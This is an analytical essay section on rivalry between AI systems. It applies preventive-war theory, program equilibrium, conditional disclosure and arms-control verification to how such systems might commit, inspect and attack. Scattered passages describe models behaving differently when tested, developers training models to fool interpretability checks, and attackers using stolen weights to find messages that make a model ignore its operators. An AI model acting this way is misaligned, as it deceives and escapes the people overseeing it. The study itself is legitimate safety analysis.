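- India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant several times in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved one raid before calling it off at the last minute.
- The United States considered attacking North Korea in 1994 but reached a diplomatic agreement instead.

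Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, so the record is less reassuring than it was in 2012. Fuhrmann and Kreps had thought an attack on Iran less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with either country and had spread its program over many sites.

American planning against China's nuclear program shows how a state can decide that preventing a shift in power isn't worth a war. According to the National Security Archive (2001), President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the program or sending covert paramilitary forces, and American officials discussed preventive action with Taiwan. Burr and Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* gives the most detailed account of these discussions. Fuhrmann adds that the options included tactical nuclear weapons.

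A State Department study then concluded that a Chinese bomb would change little. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), the study predicted that the United States would keep its overwhelming military advantage even if China built intercontinental missiles. The likely problems would still be border clashes and Chinese support for revolutions elsewhere, so the study recommended no change in policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favourably, and China tested its first bomb in 1964 without an American attack. In Powell's terms, the expected shift in power was small compared with what a war would destroy. Fuhrmann also reports that officials thought the military consequences of an attack would be too severe.

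Fear of the consequences doesn't explain every case of restraint. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), a statistical analysis of cases from 1941 to 2000, found that the perceived threat mattered more in decisions about attacking nuclear programs than the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation. Yet Fuhrmann's examples include Indian officials who feared condemnation, and President George W. Bush, who declined to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback". Such fears may have stopped particular attacks without being a reliable deterrent.

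The practical lessons of past strikes apply to AI better than the political ones. Israel's two raids destroyed their targets partly because each program depended on one main site. In 1991, the United States failed to destroy some Iraqi facilities because it didn't know they existed or where they were. An AI system with many copies and backups would be more like the Iraqi program of 1991 than a single reactor.

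### How quickly AI could shift the balance

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power as AI develops. Models improve as developers use more data and computing power, they sometimes gain an ability abruptly, and they increasingly help build their successors. Goldstein is writing about war between AI and humanity, where only one side improves in these ways. If two rival AI systems improve at the same rate, neither necessarily gains on the other.

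According to research on war that Goldstein cites, the speed of a shift in power is dangerous in itself. Leaders tend to treat a rapid shift as a sign that the rival will end up far ahead, and they have less time to find allies or negotiate.

If faster AI progress made power shift twice as fast, a change that would have taken six periods would take three. In Powell's example, A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3. A peaceful bargain is possible if that fall takes six periods, but not if it takes three.

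Faster progress also makes any given delay more serious. If the pace doubles, a six-month delay leaves a developer as far behind as a one-year delay did before.

### Sabotage between governments

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied the logic of preventive attack to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state bid aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first by covert cyberattacks and ultimately by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and expect the threat of it to discourage such bids. The proposal concerns governments attacking one another's projects, not AI systems attacking each other on their own initiative.

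This resembles Debs and Monteiro's case of visible investment, in which the threat of attack keeps the peace, so it depends on whether governments can see what their rivals are doing. Jason Ross Arnold criticised this dependence in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A huge data centre is easy to find, but satellites may not detect a better training method. A government may therefore let a dangerous project continue because it sees nothing, or attack a harmless one because it fears it has missed something.

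In 2025, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it is attacked, and an attack is usually easy to recognise. A government that threatens sabotage has to decide when a rival's research has gone too far, and the rival may not know where that line is.

Sabotage would destroy much less than a war, which makes the threat more believable but attacks more tempting. If an attack could settle the rivalry while destroying only 2 percent of the prize, then under Powell's condition, a patient side that expected its chance of winning to fall by more than 2 percentage points would have reason to attack.

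Sabotage might only delay a project. In Powell's first example, delaying the shift by one period raises the value of peace to A from 4.96 to about 5.46. A would therefore gain only if its losses from the sabotage, including any from retaliation, were less than about 0.5. A would then face the same decision in the next period, against a rival that had probably moved its backups and hidden its work more carefully.

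## Cooperation between AI systems that can read each other's code

In Powell's model, a side that is growing stronger may provoke a preventive attack because it can't bind itself to a promise that it will later want to break. A computer program might be able to make a binding promise, since its rival can read the instructions that will carry it out. Reading each other's code could also stop the chain of suspicion between two systems, but both uses require them to stop hiding from each other.

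Most work on this idea uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Between rival AI systems, cooperating could mean leaving the other's chips alone, and defecting could mean trying to seize them. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses these payoffs, with A's listed first:

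| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the game is played only once, A gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. In Ou's strike game, mutual restraint is often an equilibrium, so two peaceful sides only need to believe in each other's restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, believing that the other player will cooperate isn't enough, because a player who is sure of it still does better by defecting.

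### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game so that each player submits a program, which can read the other player's program before it chooses. Suppose both players submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two programs match, so both players get 3. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing only their own program, so the pair is a program equilibrium. McAfee and Howard had each described the same program in the 1980s.

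This program is fragile because it compares texts. If one programmer types an extra space, the programs no longer match and both defect. Two companies that developed their systems separately would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

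Looser checks of an opponent's code are easy to fool. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponent's code for particular words. The winner, as he remembered it, contained the right words but defected anyway.

Tennenholtz also proved that matching programs can support many outcomes besides the fair one. Any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if each player gets at least as much as it could get when the others do their worst to it, which is 1 here. Suppose the agreed program makes each player defect if the other's program doesn't match. If the programs do match, A always cooperates and B cooperates only 35 percent of the time. A then averages 0.35 × 3 = 1.05, and B averages 0.35 × 3 + 0.65 × 4 = 3.65. A has no reason to submit a different program, because it would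 then get at most 1.

Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Oesterheld told Filan that he has mixed feelings about such theorems because they allow so many bad outcomes, though game theorists often regard the theorems as good news.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues replaced text comparison with a search for a mathematical proof. Their program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

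Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. This is hard to see, since each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists whether two FairBots would cooperate, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules for proving statements. If such a system can prove that "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

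1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates, and would therefore cooperate. P would then be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the code of the two programs, so the formal system can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

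The argument depends only on what the programs do, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. But the same reasoning can produce a bad outcome. If a program defects when it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, two copies of it will defect.

Barasz and colleagues worked mainly with programs that can search through every possible proof, which no real computer can do. Critch proved that the result still holds when each program considers only proofs up to some maximum length, if both limits are large enough. The limits can differ. If they are too low to allow any proof, both programs defect.

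Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, proposed a program with an easier task. It cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's. The proof is trivial against a copy of itself, because the two halves of that implication are identical. They warn that the outcomes of such games are still counterintuitive, and that programs expected to defect against each other may cooperate.

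FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate with everybody, although it could get 4 by defecting against them. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with its own copies and with FairBot, but exploits programs that cooperate with everybody. An AI system that gave up its means of retaliation as a gesture of goodwill would do badly against a rival like PrudentBot.

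Proofs of this kind may not be feasible for modern AI systems. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Cooperation by simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if two programs both do this, A simulates B, which simulates A, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding a small probability, ε, of cooperating outright:

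- With probability ε, cooperate.
- Otherwise, run the other program against this one and do whatever it does.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the program meets a copy of itself. It starts a simulation 95 percent of the time, the simulated copy does the same, and so on until some copy cooperates outright. Every copy above it in the chain then cooperates too, so both players always get 3. The average chain has 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations, and about six chains in a thousand reach 100 simulations.

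Now suppose that the opponent submits a different program, which cooperates with probability *c*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *m* = 0.05 + 0.95*c*. In the payoff table, a player gets 1, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 if it cooperates itself. The opponent's average payoff is therefore

1 + 3*m* − *c* = 1.15 + 1.85*c*.

When ε is 0.05, the opponent gets 1.15 if it always defects, 2.075 if it cooperates half the time, and 3 if it always cooperates. For any ε, an opponent that cooperates with probability *c* gets 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*, so it does better by cooperating more often as long as ε is below two-thirds.

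The program is slightly exploitable. Against an opponent that always defects, it still cooperates 5 percent of the time, so its average payoff is 0.95 instead of 1. That loss is trivial in this game, but holding back 5 percent of the time could be fatal against a rival that attacked regardless. Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces this danger but lengthens the average chain to 99 simulations.

In the 2022 note, Oesterheld showed that programs using proofs can cooperate with programs using simulation. The argument is simplest for the proof-based program that Critch, Dennis and Russell proposed. If that program cooperates, the simulating program will too, either outright or by copying it. The proof-based program can prove this from the code, so it cooperates. PrudentBot needs a small change because the simulating program sometimes cooperates even with a program that always defects. Tennenholtz's matching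 program defects against all of these programs.

Simulation is harder with three or more players. If every program simulates two others, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and their number grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when the simulations stop. The programs can then again support almost any outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

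Without a shared sequence of random numbers, some of those outcomes are impossible. Suppose one player defects a tenth of the time, and two others must act together to punish it. If each runs one simulation with its own random numbers, both see a defection only one time in a hundred.

### Revealing secrets only to a rival that is bound

The players in these games know everything about each other except what the other will choose. Rival AI systems would also have secrets, and an earlier section described how private information about strength can cause war. In that section's main example, B doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.5, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B does best to offer A only 0.4 of the prize, which A refuses if it is strong.

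Even if A is strong, it may be unwilling to prove it, because the proof would also reveal a weak point. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country with a weak point in one of two places, and any inspection of its army would reveal which. Suppose the same is true of A. If B makes a sneak attack on the weak point, B gains 0.05 and A loses 0.2. If B attacks the other place, B loses 0.1. B won't attack without knowing which place is weak, since a guess would lose it 0.025 on average.

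If a strong A lets B inspect it, B will offer 0.8 of the prize but also attack the weak point, leaving A with 0.6. A can get 0.8 by fighting, so it refuses the inspection and war follows.

Under conditional disclosure, A reveals its private information only if B is bound to use it in an agreed way. Suppose B's program must give 0.85 of the prize to a strong A and 0.5 to a weak one, and must not exploit the weak point. A strong A then gets 0.85 instead of 0.8, and a weak A gets 0.5 instead of 0.4. B averages 0.325 instead of 0.3, so both gain from avoiding the war.

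DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a general theorem about such arrangements. It makes three main assumptions:

- Each player can prove its private information or withhold it, but can't fake it.
- Each player commits to a program that determines both what it does and to whom it reveals its information, depending on the other players' programs.
- The players can all use the same trustworthy source of random numbers.

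Under these assumptions, an outcome can be an equilibrium if it is achievable and gives each player at least what that player could expect if the others punished them. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse. Players who submit the agreed program share their information with one another and withhold it from anyone who submits a different one. That player then faces punishment without knowing what the others know.

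The theorem shows that players could in principle avoid wars caused by private information. They might not, because many worse outcomes are also equilibria. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe the theorem as an idealized standard and say that no current institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet it.

The programs in the theorem recognize only exact matches, as Tennenholtz's do. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also built a version that uses simulation. A player can gain by deviating from it, but by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of that payoff when ε is 0.01. This version works only if a program can't tell whether it is running in a simulation. Otherwise it could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

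### Exchanging copies for inspection

A system that shares its code may reveal private information before the other system has committed to anything. It could avoid this by keeping its strategy and its private information in separate modules and sharing only the strategy module.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that the AI systems place copies of themselves together in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act on anything outside the box. They work out what each side has committed to do and to reveal, and report only that to the original systems. If a copy tries to send out information that the other side's program withholds, the box deletes its contents. The box makes no decisions about the dispute, so the two sides don't need a mediator.

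Both systems do need to trust the box. If B built it, A would have to check it for hidden connections before putting in a copy that knew A's weak points. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention cryptographic methods that let several parties compute a result together without revealing their data to one another. These might reduce the need to trust whoever built the box, but nobody has shown that the proposal would work for two large AI systems.

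### Whether the code shown is the code running

In Tennenholtz's game, a shared computer runs the programs the players submit, so the code each player reads is the code that determines the outcome. A rival AI system runs on its own machines and could show one program while running another, an obstacle that DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge.

A chip that signed a record of the software it was running would help a rival verify the system's code, if the rival trusted the chip's manufacturer. But the record would cover only that chip. A system with many copies could commit the inspected copy to cooperating and attack with another, so an inspector would need to know about every machine the system could run on. Backups and rented hardware, which protect a system from attack, make those machines harder to track.

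Two systems could also put part of the agreement on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, where people can publish programs that hold money and pay it out under fixed conditions. Both systems can read such a program and confirm that it is the one running. The program could control a deposit, but it couldn't stop either system from breaking into the other's machines, and somebody would still have to establish who had attacked whom.

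A program can also be replaced after it has been inspected. In Powell's example, B must keep its promise after it has become strong, so inspecting its program beforehand helps only if neither B nor its human operators can replace it later. A program that nobody can change would solve the commitment problem, but few operators would want to run one on an important system, because they couldn't correct its mistakes.

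### What a rival could read in trained weights

Even genuine code may reveal little, because the program that runs a model may be short and clear while the billions of weights it uses are hard to interpret.

Simulation partly avoids this problem, because a rival can run a model without understanding it. But the model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in a real encounter. The rival also needs the model's weights to run the simulation, and a later section discusses what an attacker could do with them.

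Researchers can now read some of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's interpretability team has trained the company's model Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. The team also describes a kind of mental workspace in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its answers. If such tools were reliable, an inspector could look for signs that a model was planning an attack or knew it was being tested.

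According to Anthropic, these methods make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning. A developer benefits even from a tool that catches only some bad behaviour, but a rival that gives up its chance to strike first needs to know how the model will behave in situations that haven't arisen yet. Anthropic also studies a model it trained itself, while a hostile developer could train its model to produce reassuring readings.

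Partial knowledge may still be enough for some agreements. Oesterheld told Filan that two players might know each other's prompts, the written instructions given to a language model, without being able to do much with the weights. He also mentioned research in which each player learns only how similar the other player is to it. In some cases this leads only to good equilibria, while full access to the code allows both good and bad ones.

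### Language models that write and read programs

An AI system could also write a short program and let that program make the choice. Its rival would then need to understand only the program, not the weights of the model that wrote it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests whether language models can read and write such programs.

For the reading test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used 239 human-written programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. A model saw the code and had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. In one version, they removed explanatory comments and hid the programs' names. In another, they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

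The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly 87.6 percent of the time on the original code, 88 percent with the programs' names hidden, and 84.2 percent with all names replaced, so it was following the logic of the code and not just recognizing well-known strategies by name. Several models did much better when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

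An error rate of one in eight would be dangerous if a mistake could mean destruction. The models are well over a year old, and newer ones would probably do better. But nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader, as a hostile rival might.

In the writing test, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, and in each the two programs played a ten-round game. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one and see how the earlier games went. A program could also read the opposing program while it played. The test used the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid, gain a point for each coin of their own colour, and lose two points when the other player takes one of theirs.

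Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting their opponent, and a third group to deceive when this was useful. They ran each pairing ten times.

The deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents. They and the purely score-maximizing agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then calculated what would happen if the types that scored above average became more common. In the Coin Game, the purely score-maximizing agents took over completely. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

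These results are only weak evidence that reading code leads to cooperation. The programs read their opponent's code much less after the first stage. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. That strategy works because the game is repeated, and it doesn't require access to the other's code. A single game in which the first defection could destroy the other player would be a better test of program equilibrium. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite earlier work by Hutter, in which agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate even though they were transparent to each other.

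### Inspection time and the race to commit

Inspection takes time, and a rival could attack before the inspection is finished. If one simulation of a large model took ten seconds, an average chain would take about three minutes with ε at 0.05 and more than sixteen minutes with ε at 0.01. Oesterheld suggests that two programs that recognize each other as the simulating kind could draw the length of the chain at random instead of running every simulation. Two systems could also inspect each other long before any dispute, but they would have to repeat the inspection whenever either one changed.

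A player may also gain by committing before it has read the other's program. Suppose B publishes a program that cooperates 35 percent of the time if A always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If A can no longer influence B's choice, it does best to always cooperate, which earns it 1.05 instead of 1. A would have done better by publishing the same demand first. But if both publish it without waiting to read the other's program, neither demand is met and both get 1. Clifton and colleagues warned about this kind of miscoordination.

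Moving first can also help both sides. Oesterheld points out that if one player's program is fixed before the other player chooses, the first program can run the second and copy its output, with no need for ε. The second player then does best by cooperating, and both get 3, though a selfish first player would demand more.

Developers could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on which outcomes are fair, or by writing programs that accept any of several outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton consider such coordination or flexibility important for avoiding failures. But if a program is known to accept several outcomes, its rival has a reason to commit early to the one the rival prefers.

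## When openness helps an attacker choose targets

Two AI systems that inspect each other's code and machines can make agreements that systems that hide from each other can't. But a system that counts its rival's machines also learns where they are, so an inspection meant to keep the peace can help an attack succeed.

### The condition for an agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They use it to explain why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although arming, like war, wastes resources that both sides could keep. In their model, B could secretly build a new weapon, and A could respond by attacking or by arming as well. An agreement has to meet two requirements:

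- **Transparency.** A must be likely enough to detect secret arming that B would lose by trying it.
- **Security.** Inspections must not help A so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement.

Let τmin be the lowest chance of detection that deters B from arming, and τmax the highest chance that inspections can provide without making an attack too attractive. If A can't reach τmin with its own spies and satellites, an agreement exists if and only if τmin is no higher than τmax.

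As in Powell's example, suppose the prize is worth 1 in every period and 10 in total, because each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. War is worth 6 to A and 2 to B. In any period, B can spend 0.2 on a secret program that has a 30 percent chance of producing a weapon by the next period. Once armed, B could get 7 by fighting. Without an agreement, A does best to attack at once.

An agreement saves the 2 that war would destroy. If A gives all of this to B, B can expect 4 from the next period on by complying. If B arms instead, it gets 7 if the program succeeds, 2 if it fails and A detects it, and 4 if it fails undetected. After discounting these payoffs and subtracting the 0.2 B spends on the program, B does worse by arming than by complying if A's chance of detection is at least 48 percent.

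Now suppose that A's own chance is only 20 percent, so it has to inspect. If every further 10 percentage points make war worth 0.1 more to A and 0.1 less to B, τmin rises to 56 percent, because A wants more for keeping the peace and has less left to reward B. τmax is 92 percent, because above that no split gives both A what it could get by attacking and B what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. An agreement is possible between 56 and 92 percent. But if every 10 points shift the value of war by 0.2, τmin is 70 percent and τmax is 56, so no level of inspection works.

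If inspections gave A no military advantage, some agreement would always be possible, because B could admit more inspectors no matter how tempted it was to cheat. Distrust alone therefore doesn't explain why arms agreements are rare.

### Evidence from arms control

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the ships without anyone's permission. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, and checking the factories would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how small its stocks of war material were.

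In Iraq after 1991, convincing inspections would have had to cover Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid his weapons programs and protected him from assassination. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors because he feared for his regime, and they reject the common explanation that he wanted to keep Iran in doubt about his weapons. If they are right, inspections that posed less danger to him might have prevented the 2003 war.

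The superpowers found safer inspections for their 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed access to any site at any time, then realised it couldn't accept this itself. It later proposed limiting the most intrusive checks to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

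These cases fit the theory, but Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said. Officials may cite spying when they have other reasons to object. By the second round of the missile talks, for example, Soviet leaders had concluded that their military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

### Better sensors and hidden weapons

A state can also lose the protection of secrecy without agreeing to inspections. Lieber and Press (2017), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, argue that better sensors and more accurate missiles improve the odds of a successful counterforce strike, one aimed at the other side's means of retaliating. States have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos, hiding them, and having many. In 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo.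 Lieber and Press put the current chance at about 90 percent.

If an attacker aims two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently, about 166 silos survive at the old rate and about two at the new one. Even at the new rate, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one silo survives, and that chance might be enough to deter the attack.

Critics of Lieber and Press mostly accept the figures for silos but doubt that hidden weapons have become so vulnerable. In a 2018 exchange of letters, Alvin Saperstein replied that the argument showed no serious threat to submarines deep in the ocean, and Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald objected that it listed improvements in searching but not in hiding. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, found no valid technical basis for doubting the safety of American missile submarines. Lieber and Press answered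 that the United States had at times trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine, so submarines are not inherently safe.

Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that this evidence dates from the Cold War because current data are secret. Lieber and Press also showed that sensors could cover much of North Korea's road network, but they concede that the result doesn't apply to countries as large as Russia or China. Ludvik adds that small nuclear arsenals have always been vulnerable, yet no crisis between a small nuclear power and a much stronger one has ended in a disarming strike.

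Hiding can also be cheap. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes a 1980s Soviet program to build a missile launcher that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite image, an analyst could not have picked it out among hundreds of thousands of real lorries.

A large data centre resembles a missile silo, since it can't move and rivals can find it. A small copy of an AI system on a rented machine is more like a disguised missile launcher. Better sensors would therefore mainly endanger a system that has no such copies.

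### What an AI system would expose

A rival would learn more about how a system behaves from its weights than from anything else the system could disclose, but the weights would also make the system's weaknesses much easier to find. Suppose one message in a million would make the model ignore its operators' instructions. A rival without the weights would have to try about a million messages on the live system, on average, and the operators might notice. With the weights, it could try them on its own machines, where nobody else would see.

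An attacker with a copy of the model can use the same mathematics that developers use in training to calculate how a small change in a message would change the output, then keep adjusting the message toward the output it wants. It can also study the model's internal activity to look for inputs that stop the model from noticing something suspicious. Whatever works on the stolen or shared copy should work on every other copy with the same weights and instructions. The operators could retrain the model after the inspection, but then they would be running a model that had not been inspected.

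Source code (here, the ordinary software around the model) is easier to understand than weights. Disclosing it could prove that the software blocks certain actions, but would also expose any flaws to an intruder. Revealing backup sites would spare an attacker the risk of scouting for them.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's theory to a possible US-China agreement to declare large training runs. Records of chip use could show that a run stayed below a limit. They could also reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. A rival could store the records and analyse them later with better AI, so states might become less willing to accept monitoring as it improves.

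Disclosing a hash of the model's weights file is much safer. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. It changes if any part of the file changes, but nobody can recover the weights from it.

| Disclosure | What it proves | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | That two inspections concern the same model | When the operators change the model |
| Full weights | How the model behaves in any test the rival runs | Its weaknesses and abilities; the rival also gains a working copy |
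| Source code | What rules the software follows, if it is the code in use | Flaws that an intruder could exploit |
| Hardware locations | A minimum for the system's computing power | Targets for sabotage or bombing |
| Backup sites | That the system could return after losing its main site | What an attacker must destroy to prevent its return |
| Records of chip use | Whether declared work matches the chips' activity | Spare capacity, bottlenecks and the pace of development |

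Conditional disclosure, described in the previous section, would reduce the danger by limiting how the rival can use what it learns. Another approach is to let the rival check a single fact without learning anything else.

### A warhead check that reveals nothing about the warhead

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser, Barak and Goldston illustrate this with marbles in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012). Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold equal numbers of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob checks nine pairs of his choice. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If the totals match, the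 bags held equal numbers. Bob can't work out how many marbles came from the bags because he doesn't know how many were already in the buckets.

Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar problem. They need to know that a warhead offered for dismantling is real, but its owner, the host, can't let them learn how it works. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, propose never measuring the secret information at all. The procedure in their 2013 paper *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* uses detectors that form a bubble when a neutron hits them and contain no electronics that anyone could tamper with:

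1. The inspector picks a warhead at random from a deployment site, where it is likely to be genuine. This is the template. Both the template and the warhead under test stay in sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a final count, say 1,000 bubbles for every detector. An empty neutron beam would produce about that many.
3. The inspector announces which angles and detector positions to measure.
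4. The host knows the design, so it can predict each count. If a genuine warhead should produce 600 bubbles at some position, the host secretly preloads two detectors with 400 each.
5. The inspector chooses which detector of each pair to use on the template and which on the test item.
6. Both items go in front of the beam. If they match, every detector ends up near 1,000, which the inspector knew in advance.

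If the test item is a fake that produces 700 bubbles at that position, its detector ends at 1,100, well outside the normal random variation of about 32. The host could try to hide this by preloading one detector with only 300, but the inspector might use that detector on the template, where it would end at 900. According to Glaser (2015), the inspector's confidence is 50 percent after one such round and 95 percent after five.

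In a 2013 simulation, Glaser and colleagues replaced the tungsten rings in a non-nuclear test object with lead. When they set the test to reject 5 percent of genuine items, which inspectors would then retest, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 percent of the fakes. They still had to show in practice that they could control the neutron source closely enough, and that nobody could tell preloaded bubbles from new ones.

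The check proves that an item matches the template, but not that the template is genuine or that the host has no other warheads somewhere the inspector doesn't know about.

### Proofs about AI computation

Cryptographers have built similar proofs for AI models. The operator publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to particular weights without revealing them. The operator can then prove that those weights produced a given output from a given input. Checking the proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that one system takes about 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters processed 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text. Proving one step of a limited kind of retraining takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

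This overhead may be falling quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a system from the company Attestable that handles 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one chip, although the tasks and security levels differ too much for a direct comparison.

Other proofs concern training. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), an operator proves that a trained model reaches a claimed score on inputs that an auditor chooses. The published times are estimates for models of different sizes, calculated by adding up the times of individual operations on made-up data rather than measured in a complete audit of a working model.

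Some methods accept weaker guarantees in return for speed. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues have the operator commit to every intermediate step and then reveal only a few that the checker picks at random. Another difficulty, noted in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026), is that when a computation relies on outside sources of information, there are known limits on how much shorter a check can be than the computation, even when secrecy isn't required.

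Relying on chips that sign a record of what they run, as in the previous section, is much faster. This already works for fairly large models. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model running on an Nvidia H100 chip in its protected mode. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic method of matching hashes as nearly solved in theory, but warns that existing chips may not be secure enough for agreements between states.

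*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to work without a chip that both sides trust. Devices on every cable into and out of a data centre would hash all the traffic. The operator would keep the original data, and an inspector could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check whether the data matched the declared work. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of revealing it.

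Cankaya and colleagues have designed the device but not built it. They expect a small team of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration version. The device would make it hard to send the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it wouldn't directly stop the work itself. An attack on a rival over the network would leave a record too, but the inspector might not examine that record until the attack was over.

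### Facts that no proof can rule out

All these methods prove something about a model, computation or site that the operator has declared, but none can prove that the operator has nothing else. Daley writes of monitoring in general, "We will not prove the negative," and the design by Cankaya and colleagues does not cover undeclared computing resources.

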